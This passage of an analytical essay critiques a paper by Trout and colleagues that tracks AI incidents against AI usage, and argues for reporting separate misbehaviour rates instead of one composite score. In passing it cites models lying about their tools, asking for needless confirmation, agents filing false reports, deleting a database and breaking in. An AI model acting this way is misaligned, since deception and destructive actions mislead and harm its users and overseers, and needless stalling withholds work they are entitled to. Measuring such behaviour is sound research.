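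They suspect that growing under-reporting is much the stronger of the two effects on the AI Incident Database. That would undermine their main result, because the ratio also falls if a smaller share of failures becomes public. Even if the true rate had stayed the same, a drop in the recorded share to about a fifth of its 2023 level would explain the whole fall. This seems possible because use has grown 19-fold, and journalists and volunteer editors can't produce 19 times as many stories and entries.

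Dropping one or two series can't rule this out, for the same reason that the World Bank's tests can't rule out shared errors. News stories and lawsuits both take time and attention, and neither is likely to grow as fast as use.

The combined ratio of incidents to use fell by more than half per year on average, but the only comparison that takes both figures from the same company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12 per cent. Better detection may have hidden some of the improvement at OpenAI, but the estimate still depends heavily on the choice of data.

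The index is also a weak measure of AI misbehaviour. Account bans and child abuse reports mostly concern what users did. The lawsuits include copyright disputes over training data, and many of the AI Incident Database's entries are cases of misuse. Counts of moderation can also change for reasons unrelated to how models behave. In 2024, a change of policy led to OpenAI's mass removal of shared links, which accounted for over 80 per cent of the actions the company took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues sensibly excluded this removal, which would otherwise have greatly changed OpenAI's figures.

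The paper is reasonable evidence that public reports and lawsuits have grown more slowly than AI use, but weak evidence that AI systems misbehave less often. Trout and colleagues call their conclusion "directional but not definitive". They note that the ratio doesn't measure how severe the incidents are, and elsewhere in the report they argue that the worst incidents are becoming more serious.

### One score or several

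A single score is easy to understand, and combining several measurements of the same thing can reduce random error. But the World Bank, which has more experience of this than any AI organisation, does not combine its six indicators into one. Jiang and colleagues explain that the result would be too broad to interpret. Many sources also contribute to several indicators, so a reliable margin of error would be hard to calculate. On its *Worldwide Governance Indicators* website (2025), the World Bank encourages users to look at the separate figures behind each score as well as the score itself.

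These arguments apply even more strongly to AI misbehaviour, because one kind can become more common while another becomes less common. For example, GPT-5.4 lied about its tools more often than GPT-5.2 but asked for needless confirmation less often. To combine these results, someone has to decide how many needless questions are as bad as one lie. No statistical method can determine that number, and any weight hidden in a score will be wrong for some of its users.

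An insurer has a better case for a single number, because it can convert everything into money. Suppose that in every million sessions an agent makes 200 false reports, which cost $5 each, and deletes one database, which costs $50,000. The expected loss is $51,000. Halving the false reports would cut the total number of incidents by about half but the expected loss by only about 1 per cent. A hospital that relies on those reports might still consider this a great improvement. The insurer and the hospital can both use the two separate rates, which they could not recover from a published total.

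Reporting separate figures also makes it possible to leave one blank. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, for example from 1 in 1,000 sessions to less than 1 in 100,000. Audits might give a usable rate for false reports while the rate of break-ins is unknown. A composite score would have to leave out the break-ins or include a guess, and readers could not tell how much of the score came from that guess.
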